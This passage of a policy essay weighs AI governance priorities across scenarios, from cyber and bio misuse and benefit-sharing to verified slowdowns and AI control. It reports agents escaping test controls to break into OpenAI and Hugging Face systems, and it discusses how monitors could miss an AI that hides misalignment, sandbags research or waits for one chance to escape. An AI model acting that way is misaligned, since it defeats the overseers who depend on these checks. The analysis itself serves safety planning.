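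The figure for doctors is weaker evidence than it looks, since a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still does the rest of the job. The point about AI companies is harder to answer because they know their own products, face little regulation, and can use AI to improve AI without waiting for hospitals to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so faster research would not by itself change society quickly.

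The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn. Because a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, the AI Futures Project attributes the two decades self-driving cars took to the amount of data that present AI needs. It sees no reason why future AI should need as much.

The reply is that audits and monitoring are useful while AI is about as capable as people, but not when it is far more capable. Relying on them then would be like relying on a good password to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. A government that fears such an agency also checks whether its own employees are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

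*AI 2027* also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear war as their example of a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters disagree about how likely that is too. On Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. In early March 2020, some people played down the worst forecasts for COVID-19 because they rested on unproven assumptions. The assumptions were unproven, but governments would still have done better to prepare. This is a good reason not to treat an uncertain risk as zero, but a weaker criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to fund research on such risks and build early warning systems.

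Most of the dispute depends on whether AI can improve itself quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor have said their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic is therefore some evidence against the thesis, although people there still direct the work.

Some members of the two groups met at a workshop in July 2025, looked for strong disagreements about the next few years, and found none. They published their shared views that November in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI is a normal technology until *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website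 at the end of 2029, even if it had beaten experts on most existing benchmarks.

Both sides also agree on many policies. According to Asterisk, they want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They would keep today's AI from running critical systems on its own and want governments to watch for a company whose AI is improving rapidly in secret. The open release of powerful models is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support it because it spreads power and helps defenders, but they accept that it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

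### Danger before transformation

For limited AI, catastrophe here means an event that kills over a million people or does over $100 billion of damage. Slow adoption offers little protection against such an event. A technology raises a country's productivity only after thousands of firms have changed how they work, but a single group of criminals can do harm as soon as they get hold of it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, but they are optimistic about misuse because they think defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

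The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* uses a formula from national security:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

AI can increase the threat by making more people capable of an attack, even if it changes little else. Because risk depends on threat multiplied by vulnerability, a government that can't reduce the threat can still reduce the risk by reducing vulnerability. If the threat doubles but defenders halve the vulnerability, the risk stays the same.

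For biological weapons, there is some direct evidence on whether AI makes beginners more capable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks. Together, the tasks model reverse genetics, a set of techniques for making organisms with chosen genetic changes. Some participants were in an internet group, and the rest could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The groups did not differ significantly on the main measure.

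This is evidence that practical skill is a barrier, and that high scores on biology tests don't translate directly into success in the laboratory. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. If the groups were equal in size and about half the participants succeeded at a task, the difference in success rates would have to be about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. A smaller benefit could matter if many people tried. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and people with some laboratory training might get more out of AI than beginners did.

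In computer security, AI systems have already done harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, about 700 of them in the attack on Hugging Face.

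According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who was responsible. On 12 July most of the agents suddenly stopped, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, after agents in a separate test broke into one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

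The damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and the agents never copied themselves elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that they kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could presumably have shut them down once it knew. But the agents had the skill to break into another company while the wider economy still looked ordinary, and criminals with a similar model could use that skill on purpose.

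The incident is mixed evidence about ordinary methods of control. OpenAI's barriers and Hugging Face's defences were both the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The barriers failed, while the defences locked out the remaining agents, but only after the break-in. A "normal accident" is a sociologist's term for a failure to be expected in a complex system, where parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. If this incident was one, stronger barriers will make such incidents rarer but won't end them, so the organisations that might be broken into need good defences too.

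### If AI is limited and dangerous

One priority is to find and fix flaws in software before attackers use them. Defenders have done this before with programs that find flaws faster than any person. These programs have been freely available for years and became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. During the transition, though, teenagers brought down some of the largest shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. They want public money for AI-assisted security tests of these places, and rewards for experts who report flaws in other systems as well as in technology companies' products. But if AI finds flaws faster than a hospital can install the fixes, the hospital may be no safer.

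Another priority is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order, and they can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. These checks are useful whether a dangerous customer learned from an AI, a textbook or a university course. Kapoor and Narayanan would also track dangerous materials and have trusted experts try to get past the controls. Because a buyer can go to the least careful supplier, screening works much better if the law requires it of every supplier.

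*Incident reporting* helps governments and other companies learn from failures. California's reporting law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. But companies can only report incidents they notice. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face about a week after it happened, so a duty to report would have been little use in that case without better monitoring.

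Limits on access are more controversial. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions can delay wider access by a few months at most. Even a short delay could be worthwhile. A company whose new model is unusually good at hacking could give it first to the people who maintain widely used software, then release it to the public three months later. The model will be much less useful to attackers if the maintainers fix the flaws in that time, but otherwise the delay will achieve very little. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure, partly because it can give defenders this kind of head start.

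Limits on who may buy access to a model also don't cover models that companies use only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was one of these, so such limits would not have prevented the incident, though rules about how companies test their own models might have.

### Preparing for many crises at once

Some attacks and accidents will happen anyway, and governments can't write a separate plan for each. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments ask what they must be able to do in a wide range of crises, instead of which crisis is most likely.

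They start with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Looking for all eight makes planners less likely to keep imagining the same crisis. For example, the United States once based a list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

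The researchers then list 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. For each scenario, they ask whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and its harm to others from 1 to 3. A government can then pick the test it cares about and count the scenarios in which each capability passes.

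| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is relevant, its effectiveness is at least 2, and its harm to others is at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | Its effectiveness is 3, and its harm to others is at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Its effectiveness is at least 2, and its harm to others is only 1 |
| Load-bearing | Its effectiveness is at least 2, and nothing can replace it |
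| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in existential scenarios |

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries scored near the top under almost every rule. Both are widely useful but seldom decide the outcome. Under the rule that counts a capability only where it is decisive, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use counted in 32%, the highest share.

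A government could therefore start on coordination before it has decided how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead agency for each class of crisis in advance, and checking whether officials have working relationships with the AI companies and allied regulators they would need. Neither step costs much. Most of the other capabilities take longer to build, and 12 of the 13 capabilities would usually need preparation before the crisis.

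If AI stays limited, the main dangers are weapons and cyberattacks. This is encouraging, because governments are better placed to deal with biological threats and cyberattacks than with loss of control. Existing agencies could improvise part of the response to those threats, whereas in some loss-of-control scenarios 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response.

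The rankings are very tentative. The researchers supplied the ratings, with at most two for each capability, and designed the library around extreme risks from transformative AI. Most of its scenarios fit GO-Science's Take-Off future better than Slow Burn. Giving every scenario equal weight still involves some prediction, because a library with many cyberattacks will favour the capabilities that help against them. A government that expects AI to stay limited would need to add its own scenarios, such as an attack that shuts down dozens of hospitals at once, before using the ranking to decide where to spend money.

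## Priorities if AI is transformative and safe

In this quadrant, AI does much of the world's work and research. "Safe" means only that AI systems do what their operators intend and no catastrophe occurs. The quadrant includes Futurama, where AI remains a useful tool, and Singularia, where it gives everyone unlimited abundance, but also a world in which a few thousand families own nearly everything. Who operates the AI, who gains from it and whose interests count are still open questions.

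Steven Byrnes points out in *Four visions of Transformative AI success* that if AIs do whatever the person in charge of them has in mind, Vladimir Putin could have a brilliant and loyal assistant. Putin's opponents could have one too, but Byrnes leaves open whether that would be enough.

Strictly, a future in which a permanent dictatorship is likely belongs in the dangerous column, along with the dominance doctrine. But preventing a dictatorship takes different work from alignment, and people who think alignment is going well have the most reason to do that work.

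### The case for speed

*Accelerationists* want AI to be developed as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made their case in his October 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto," which praised technology as a source of growth and abundance (Axios, *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, 2023). "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He called it a form of murder to let people die when AI could have saved them.

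The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out a more careful version of the argument against delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If AI would also raise annual economic growth from 3% to 10%, starting a year late would leave the economy about 6% smaller in every later year.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a risky operation and a disease that will eventually be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

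(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When waiting can make AI safer, an immediate launch is best in Bostrom's model mainly if the initial risk is low, and a delay of up to several years is usually best if it is higher. The model also counts only people alive today. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for someone who gives weight to future generations, if the delays lower existential risk. In a forum post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors.

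The accelerationist case depends on the premise that danger is low whatever the pace. About eight billion people are alive, so a year's delay that cost 62 million lives would kill about 0.8% of them. On a simple count of lives, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the whole danger is 0.1%, no delay can do that. If the danger is 10% and a year of safety work would cut it to 8%, the delay saves about 100 million lives on average. (The economist Charles Jones has modelled a similar trade between growth and risk.)

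The case for accelerationism requires the risk to stay low at any pace. Someone might think AI is safe because its developers test it carefully, and expect it to become dangerous if they hurried. That person belongs in this quadrant but has no reason to be an accelerationist.

Critics mostly attack the premise. In a 2023 Fortune reply to Andreessen, one critic asked about the lives AI could end, and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician who fears AI could kill him before he turns 65, calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He would need a different argument against someone who had shown the danger was negligible.

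### Sharing income when labour earns less

Most people live on wages. If AI does their work more cheaply, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, the data centres and the land. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. If AI makes the economy ten times as large but human work earns only 5% of the total, workers get 50 and owners get 950. The workers are poorer than before, although a tax of just over 1% on the owners' income would make up their loss.

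Society could easily afford to share the gains, so the difficulty is political. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes, and think AI and robot labour could add far more. The paper comes from Forethought, a small research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence. Average incomes could double even if most people gained nothing, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a few people might keep most of the gains.

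One option is to set up a basic income before people need it. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky doubts that unemployment will be as big a problem as people fear, and sees no clear reason why such a law would be easier to pass now than after millions of people have lost their jobs. One possible reason is that workers who have lost their jobs can no longer threaten to strike. They could still vote, so the case for acting early is strongest where elections have little influence on government.

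A national tax also does little for countries whose people own none of the leading AI companies. Forethought suggests that rivals such as the United States and China could agree in advance to share the benefits, whoever builds superintelligence first. Most people would value a guaranteed 20% of an enormous fortune more than a 20% chance of all of it, because the first fifth pays for almost everything they want. The rivals have to make the deal before anyone knows who will win, because afterwards the winner has no incentive to share. For the same reason, the agreement needs some way to bind the winner, and nobody has a reliable one.

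### Seizing power with obedient AI

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar to summarise three ways AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader instead of to an institution. They could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

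Safeguards against a coup aim to prevent any one person from giving an order that every AI system obeys. Developers can train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and test it for hidden loyalties. They can also limit the changes that even senior executives can make to it. Armies can buy AI from several suppliers, and several branches of government can oversee how they use it. These measures could fail if the person planning the coup also controls the testing.

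The same problem exists between countries. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill said that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during the transition, but that five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20% chance, all five would turn authoritarian about once in 3,000 cases. Real democracies influence one another, so the real probability would be higher. MacAskill prefers a project run by a coalition of countries to one run by the United States alone. Some readers of his group's proposal called it dystopian because the project would have to shut out competitors to stay ahead. He concedes "a huge tension" between such a project and his fear of concentrated power.

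### Deciding what values AI acts on

An AI that refuses to help with a coup is not perfectly obedient to its user. It acts on values that its developers gave it, so someone has to choose those values. MacAskill describes a range from an AI that does whatever its user wants, like a hammer, to one with goals entirely its own. Current systems are in between, because they refuse some requests.

Details of this choice could have large effects. Forethought gives the example of an AI instructed to obey both the American constitution and the president. If the president orders something that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the AI be before it refuses? Personal advice is a less dramatic case. Hundreds of millions of people already ask AI for it, and MacAskill expects them to hand over more decisions as they come to trust AI. A slight tendency to flatter users, or to encourage them to consider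 other people, would then affect much of what society does. For now, a few people at a few companies choose these tendencies.

MacAskill would like AI to have a mild concern for others and to help people reflect, without promoting a particular moral view. Wiblin objects that many people find it creepy for a machine to weigh their request against its plan to improve them, especially if people with very different beliefs wrote the plan. An AI with firmer values may also be harder to correct if those values are wrong. MacAskill acknowledges this trade-off, which is one reason to publish the values and let outsiders check whether the system follows them.

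### Animals and possible digital minds

The definition of "safe" includes no protection for beings who aren't operators, so an obedient AI would run a factory farm as efficiently as its owner asked. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky suggests that moral attitudes may change more slowly than technology, so a society that treats animals well when AI arrives might still do so after centuries' worth of invention. Bad treatment might persist too, and the society would have far more power to inflict it. Animal advocates disagree about how much this should change their work now.

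AI systems might also have experiences that matter morally, but nobody knows how to tell. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because software can be copied much faster than people can have children. If some of these beings can suffer, the rules for them could matter more than those for humans. But companies that own AI systems have a financial reason to train them not to ask for rights.

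Giving AIs the same rights as humans would not work. If every running copy of an AI had a vote, whoever made the most copies would win every election. Letting AIs own property could help them gain power over people, or it could give them less reason to seize power because they would have something to lose. Forethought therefore puts research first and suggests a few minimum standards, such as designing any sentient digital mind to be able to say what it wants and refuse a task for good reason.

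### Institutions that can decide quickly

If a century of technical progress happens in a decade, a law that takes five years to pass comes into force after fifty years' worth of change. Governments could use AI to analyse problems and draft options, but in Britain and America officials who do sensitive work can't easily use the best models available to the public. Changing procurement rules and training staff takes time, so that work has to start early. Governments could also agree on a signal that rapid change has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

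Hurried decisions will often be wrong. In Forethought's list of remedies, MacAskill proposes that major new laws expire unless legislators renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a precedent. Its founders started with interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

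Another remedy is to slow down. MacAskill thinks most political leaders would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because they could lose their position. Slower growth at the peak would give institutions more time, which is a reason to reject maximum speed even if the AI never did anything its operators didn't want. That benefit still has to outweigh the lives and growth lost to delay.

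### Survival multiplied by flourishing

These priorities compete for money and people with work to prevent catastrophe. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first of a series of essays, offers a way to compare them. He treats the value of the future as a product:

V = S × F.

*S* is the chance of *survival*, meaning that humanity avoids extinction and permanent disempowerment in the near term. *F*, for *flourishing*, is how good the future is if humanity survives, as a share of the best future it could achieve.

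MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future if it survives is only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is 8% of that of the best possible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the future perfect if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of that future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

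These figures compare the sizes of the two problems, but people choosing what to work on need to know how much their effort will achieve. Suppose a sum of money can either remove a tenth of the remaining danger or raise flourishing from 10% to 10.2%. The table gives the gain from each, in percentage points of the best possible future.

| Chance of survival | Gain from work on survival | Gain from work on flourishing |
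|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Money does more good spent on flourishing than on survival when it would raise *F* by a larger proportion than it would raise *S*. If the chance of survival is 98%, which fits this quadrant, little danger remains to remove, and work on flourishing does about ten times as much good as work on survival. At 80%, work on survival does slightly more good, even though the lack of flourishing is a problem 36 times as large.

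MacAskill considers this the main weakness of his case, because nobody knows how much any effort can improve flourishing. He claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. In favour of work on flourishing, he argues that it gets less attention, since people already have selfish reasons to avoid dying in a catastrophe. He adds that a world that has only just escaped disaster is likely to be badly run, so saving it is worth less than the simple product suggests.

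The low figure for flourishing is also disputable. MacAskill thinks that even if today's society lost its worst flaws, it could still fall far short of the best that people could achieve. Someone who thinks such a society would be nearly ideal might put *F* at 80%. If survival were also at 80%, the two problems would be equally large. *F* could even be negative if the future's suffering outweighed its good, in which case a higher chance of survival would make matters worse.

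### Whether these problems can wait

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue for working only on alignment now, not on flourishing. On this view, plans for sharing wealth or protecting digital minds won't matter if superintelligence turns out to be misaligned, and if it is aligned, people can ask it for better plans than anyone could make today.

Forethought accepts that some problems can be left to later AI. If AI will soon speed up the search for drugs, ten more years of manual searching would add little. But asking a superintelligence for advice helps only if the people who control it want good advice. A group that used weaker AI to take over a country would control the later, stronger systems, and nobody else could ask those systems to restore the balance of power. Some agreements, such as the deal to share benefits, also become impossible once the winners are known.

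Some researchers planning for AIs that act on their own judgement similarly hope to leave the difficult questions to later people with AI assistants. Byrnes answers that those people may be only slightly more capable than we are, may have less time, or may arrive too late. This is a reason to start work now, though it doesn't show that early work will be useful.

The reply to the sceptic depends most on whether early choices can become permanent. Empires and constitutions have always fallen eventually, which gives some reason to doubt that they can. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers that rulers have lost control partly because they died and couldn't choose their successors' values. AI could remove both limits. A dominant government could align an AI with its constitution and put it in charge of robot police and soldiers. The government could store copies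 of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted.

The rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. If they could secure their power for 10 years, they could use those years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Every step would have to succeed, and he doesn't claim to be confident that such events will happen. But a moderate chance of a permanent mistake is enough to justify some work now, especially on who holds power, because that determines who will make later decisions.

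For other problems, people can arrange to wait. Countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems until people have had time to think about who should own those systems. MacAskill calls the general aim *viatopia*, a condition in which existential risk is low, many moral views survive and society can still change direction. He prefers it to any detailed utopia, because locking in today's best guess could make its errors permanent. But keeping options open requires someone with enough power to stop the groups that want to close them.

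## Priorities if AI is transformative and dangerous

In this quadrant, transformative AI carries a substantial probability of existential catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, puts that probability very high. He said in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. People who share this fear support measures ranging from better laboratory research to a worldwide ban. They disagree about how hard alignment is and how much governments and companies will do.

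### If alignment is easy, hard or impossible

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the possibilities by how difficult it will be to build advanced AI that is safe.

| Case | How hard it is | Work it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The methods of 2023 are already close to sufficient | Dealing with misuse, automation and shifts of power between countries |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Finding the dangers, developing safer training methods and spreading them |
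| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gathering evidence of this, warning the world and not building such systems |

In the easier intermediate cases, Anthropic expected to make progress by refining the methods of 2023. These included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers using a written set of principles. In the harder intermediate cases, the company put more hope in *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what the calculations inside a model are doing. If making AI safe turned out to be almost hopeless, it thought it might support halting AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

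The optimistic case belongs in the transformative and safe quadrant, so a developer who can't tell the cases apart doesn't know which quadrant it is in. They are hard to tell apart because the pessimistic case may look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic compared the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. It concluded that it should act as if the pessimistic case might be true until it had enough evidence against it. It aimed most of its research at the intermediate cases, where it thought research would make the most difference.

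Anthropic also argued that safety researchers need the most powerful models, since some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. It acknowledged that such work could speed up the technology the researchers were trying to make safe. It had at first kept Claude, trained in early 2022, for research instead of releasing it. By 2026 the company was among the leading developers, AI was speeding up its research, and its head was calling for a slowdown. The need to study powerful models is a weak reason to be the first to build them, because a company a few months behind the leaders could study nearly the same dangers.

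In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how a developer might work without knowing which case is true. The developer audits a model several times during training. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier version and tries again. If attempts keep failing in the same way, it changes its plans and explains publicly why alignment looks intractable.

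This procedure depends heavily on the quality of the audits. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of producing an aligned model, and the audits pass every aligned model and catch 90% of the misaligned ones. A model that passes then has a 71% chance of being aligned (0.20 ÷ 0.28). If the audits catch only half of the misaligned models, the chance falls to 33%. Retrying until a model passes doesn't improve these figures, and a developer in a hurry might take the pass as proof of alignment.

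### If governments do little or a lot

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sorts plans by how much political will they need, from Plan A (the most) to Plan D (the least). *AI 2040* (2026), an AI Futures Project scenario he co-wrote, describes Plan A in detail and compares it with the others. It also includes a Plan S, for "shut it all down". Kokotajlo explained the scenario's versions of the plans to 80,000 Hours.

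| Plan | What the American government does | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets companies race, and works with them to put AI in charge of research and military projects | Almost none |
| C | Adds modest rules but makes sure of staying ahead of China | A few months at most |
| B | Does the same, and also sabotages Chinese AI projects | Longer than under C, if the sabotage works |
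| A | Makes a deal with China that each side can verify | About ten years |
| S | Halts all progress at the frontier | At least a few years |

The plans also differ in the resources available for safety. Under Plan D, safety researchers get whatever staff and computing power a company is willing to spare during a race. Under Plan A, safety would become the main use of the most capable AI systems for years.

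The right plan therefore depends on how hard alignment is as well as on political will. If safety work adds four months to development, Plan C could be enough. If it adds eight years, only a deal or a halt leaves enough time. If alignment is impossible, every good outcome requires never building superintelligence. Plan A allows for this too, because its pause can last as long as alignment remains unsolved.

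Kokotajlo doubts that a few months will be enough. A misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide its misalignment, so developers can't rely on finding faults by testing and then fixing them. He also expects developers to stop and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence, with each restart adding to the delay. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research.

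He and his co-authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Timewell (2026), a Japanese business column updated in October, reports lower odds of 3–15% for Plan A and 25–50% for Plan D, which makes the default the most likely path. An unlikely plan can still deserve a lot of work. Suppose the chance of extinction is 55% if the race continues and 15% under Plan A, roughly the risk Kokotajlo thinks would remain. A campaign that raised the chance of Plan A from 10% to 11% would lower the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points, saving about 32 million lives on average. It is hard to know whether any campaign would have that effect.

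There were some signs of political will in 2026. In July, Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reported that China's top diplomat had said Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global organisation for AI cooperation. Amodei's September essay won support for a slowdown from the heads of rival companies. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to Timewell. Company heads give up little by supporting a slowdown until it binds them, so their support is weaker evidence of political will than a law or a signed treaty with inspections would be.

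### Alignment research and control

Alignment research lowers the chance that transformative AI causes a catastrophe, without making transformative AI less likely. Because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, many researchers hope to get help from AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. They would first make these systems safe to use through *control*, which means limiting what an AI can do even if it has bad aims.

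Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes the measures in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The AIs run in guarded data centres whose internet connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices as they leave. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. Testers regularly try to break the system, sometimes with models they have deliberately misaligned. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, and the plan is to stop before building one.

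If the controls work, researchers can use the AIs to study alignment, starting with how to make the AIs themselves trustworthy. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve alignment in a few years. They would have to be honest because an AI that wanted its successors to share its own aims could do slightly bad research on purpose, and people might not notice the errors.

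People also can't watch everything that such fast AIs do. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Byrnes warns against describing AIs as closely supervised by humans when asked about safety, then describing the same AIs as thinking far faster than any supervisor when asked about competition. One reader pointed out that making research 30 times as fast requires AI to do at least 97% of the tasks, but also argued that properly checking only 1% of an AI's work could still rule out many dangers.

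Each point is right for a different kind of misbehaviour. If people check a random 1% of actions, an AI that misbehaves 300 times has a 95% chance of being caught at least once, while one that needs only a single harmful action has a 1% chance of being caught. Control is therefore more useful against an AI that repeatedly cheats on its research than against one that waits for a single opportunity to escape.

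### Audits and openness

Outside evaluators lower the danger indirectly, by giving people reliable information while they can still act on it. Companies have a reason to play down problems that would delay a product, and a regulator can't enforce a safety rule without knowing what is happening inside the laboratory. In 2023 Anthropic planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. METR's 2026 study of the company went further than a test of a finished model, because it covered the pace of research. But outsiders still have to take a lot on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

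Under Plan A, developers would have to publish almost everything about how they train AI, including the design of their models and their alignment methods, but customers' conversations would stay private. Safety researchers everywhere could then look for mistakes, and the public could see what values a company was giving its AI. Kokotajlo worries that a slight bias in a popular chatbot could swing an election without anyone detecting it.

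Openness makes other dangers worse, because criminals and secret projects can also use a published training method. Audits fail if a model recognises the test and behaves well only during it, or if nobody has the power to stop a project after a bad result.

### Binding rules within one country

A law can require every domestic company to meet the same safety standards. Without one, a company that spends six months on extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. His proposals include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and hiring more AI experts in government. He also suggests limits on how companies use their computing power, such as reserving 80% for customers and leaving 20% for research.

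The last rule is meant to slow AI's improvement of AI while people keep using existing products. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make this self-improvement about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval from 3.5 to 8. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, cutting research's share of a company's computing power from half to a fifth would roughly halve the speed, so a year's progress would take about two years. This is useful, but far short of the decade that Kokotajlo wants. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how fast software is improving now, or how much the improvement depends on large experiments.

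Companies could get around the rule by calling their research a service to customers, so the government would need inspectors who understand the work. Few people do, and most of them work for the companies. The AI Futures Project lists designing a regulator that companies can't capture as an unsolved problem.

### A verified slowdown

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, AI would have become superintelligent in 2030. The AI Futures Project is recommending the deal, not predicting it, but it does try to predict what would happen afterwards. The authors think most policy proposals look worse once somebody writes out, year by year, how they could succeed.

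Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. As Alexander describes it, the two governments would start by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would find existing chips through sales records and the enormous electricity use of large data centres. The chips would then go to licensed sites where each country can inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop, and Kokotajlo estimates that it would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

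The authors expect this search to find about 98.5% of the chips. They calculate that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason they don't want the slowdown to be permanent. Another is that treaties break down. The START nuclear treaties lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. Technology also improves, so a dangerous AI that needs a data centre today might later run on equipment that a university could hide.

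The countries therefore keep developing AI, under a capability limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that outperforms top human experts and use it to work on alignment. Economies still roughly double every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs.

The plan makes several demanding assumptions:

- An American president is willing to make the deal and let China verify American compliance. In the scenario's versions of Plans B, C and D, talks fail because the United States refuses inspection.
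- China prefers an enforced tie to a race that it is losing.
- Progress depends mostly on large amounts of computing power, which inspectors can find.
- Countries can prevent the theft of trained models, and can convince each other that they have.
- Control works on AI at the level of top experts, and such AI can help to solve alignment within about a decade.

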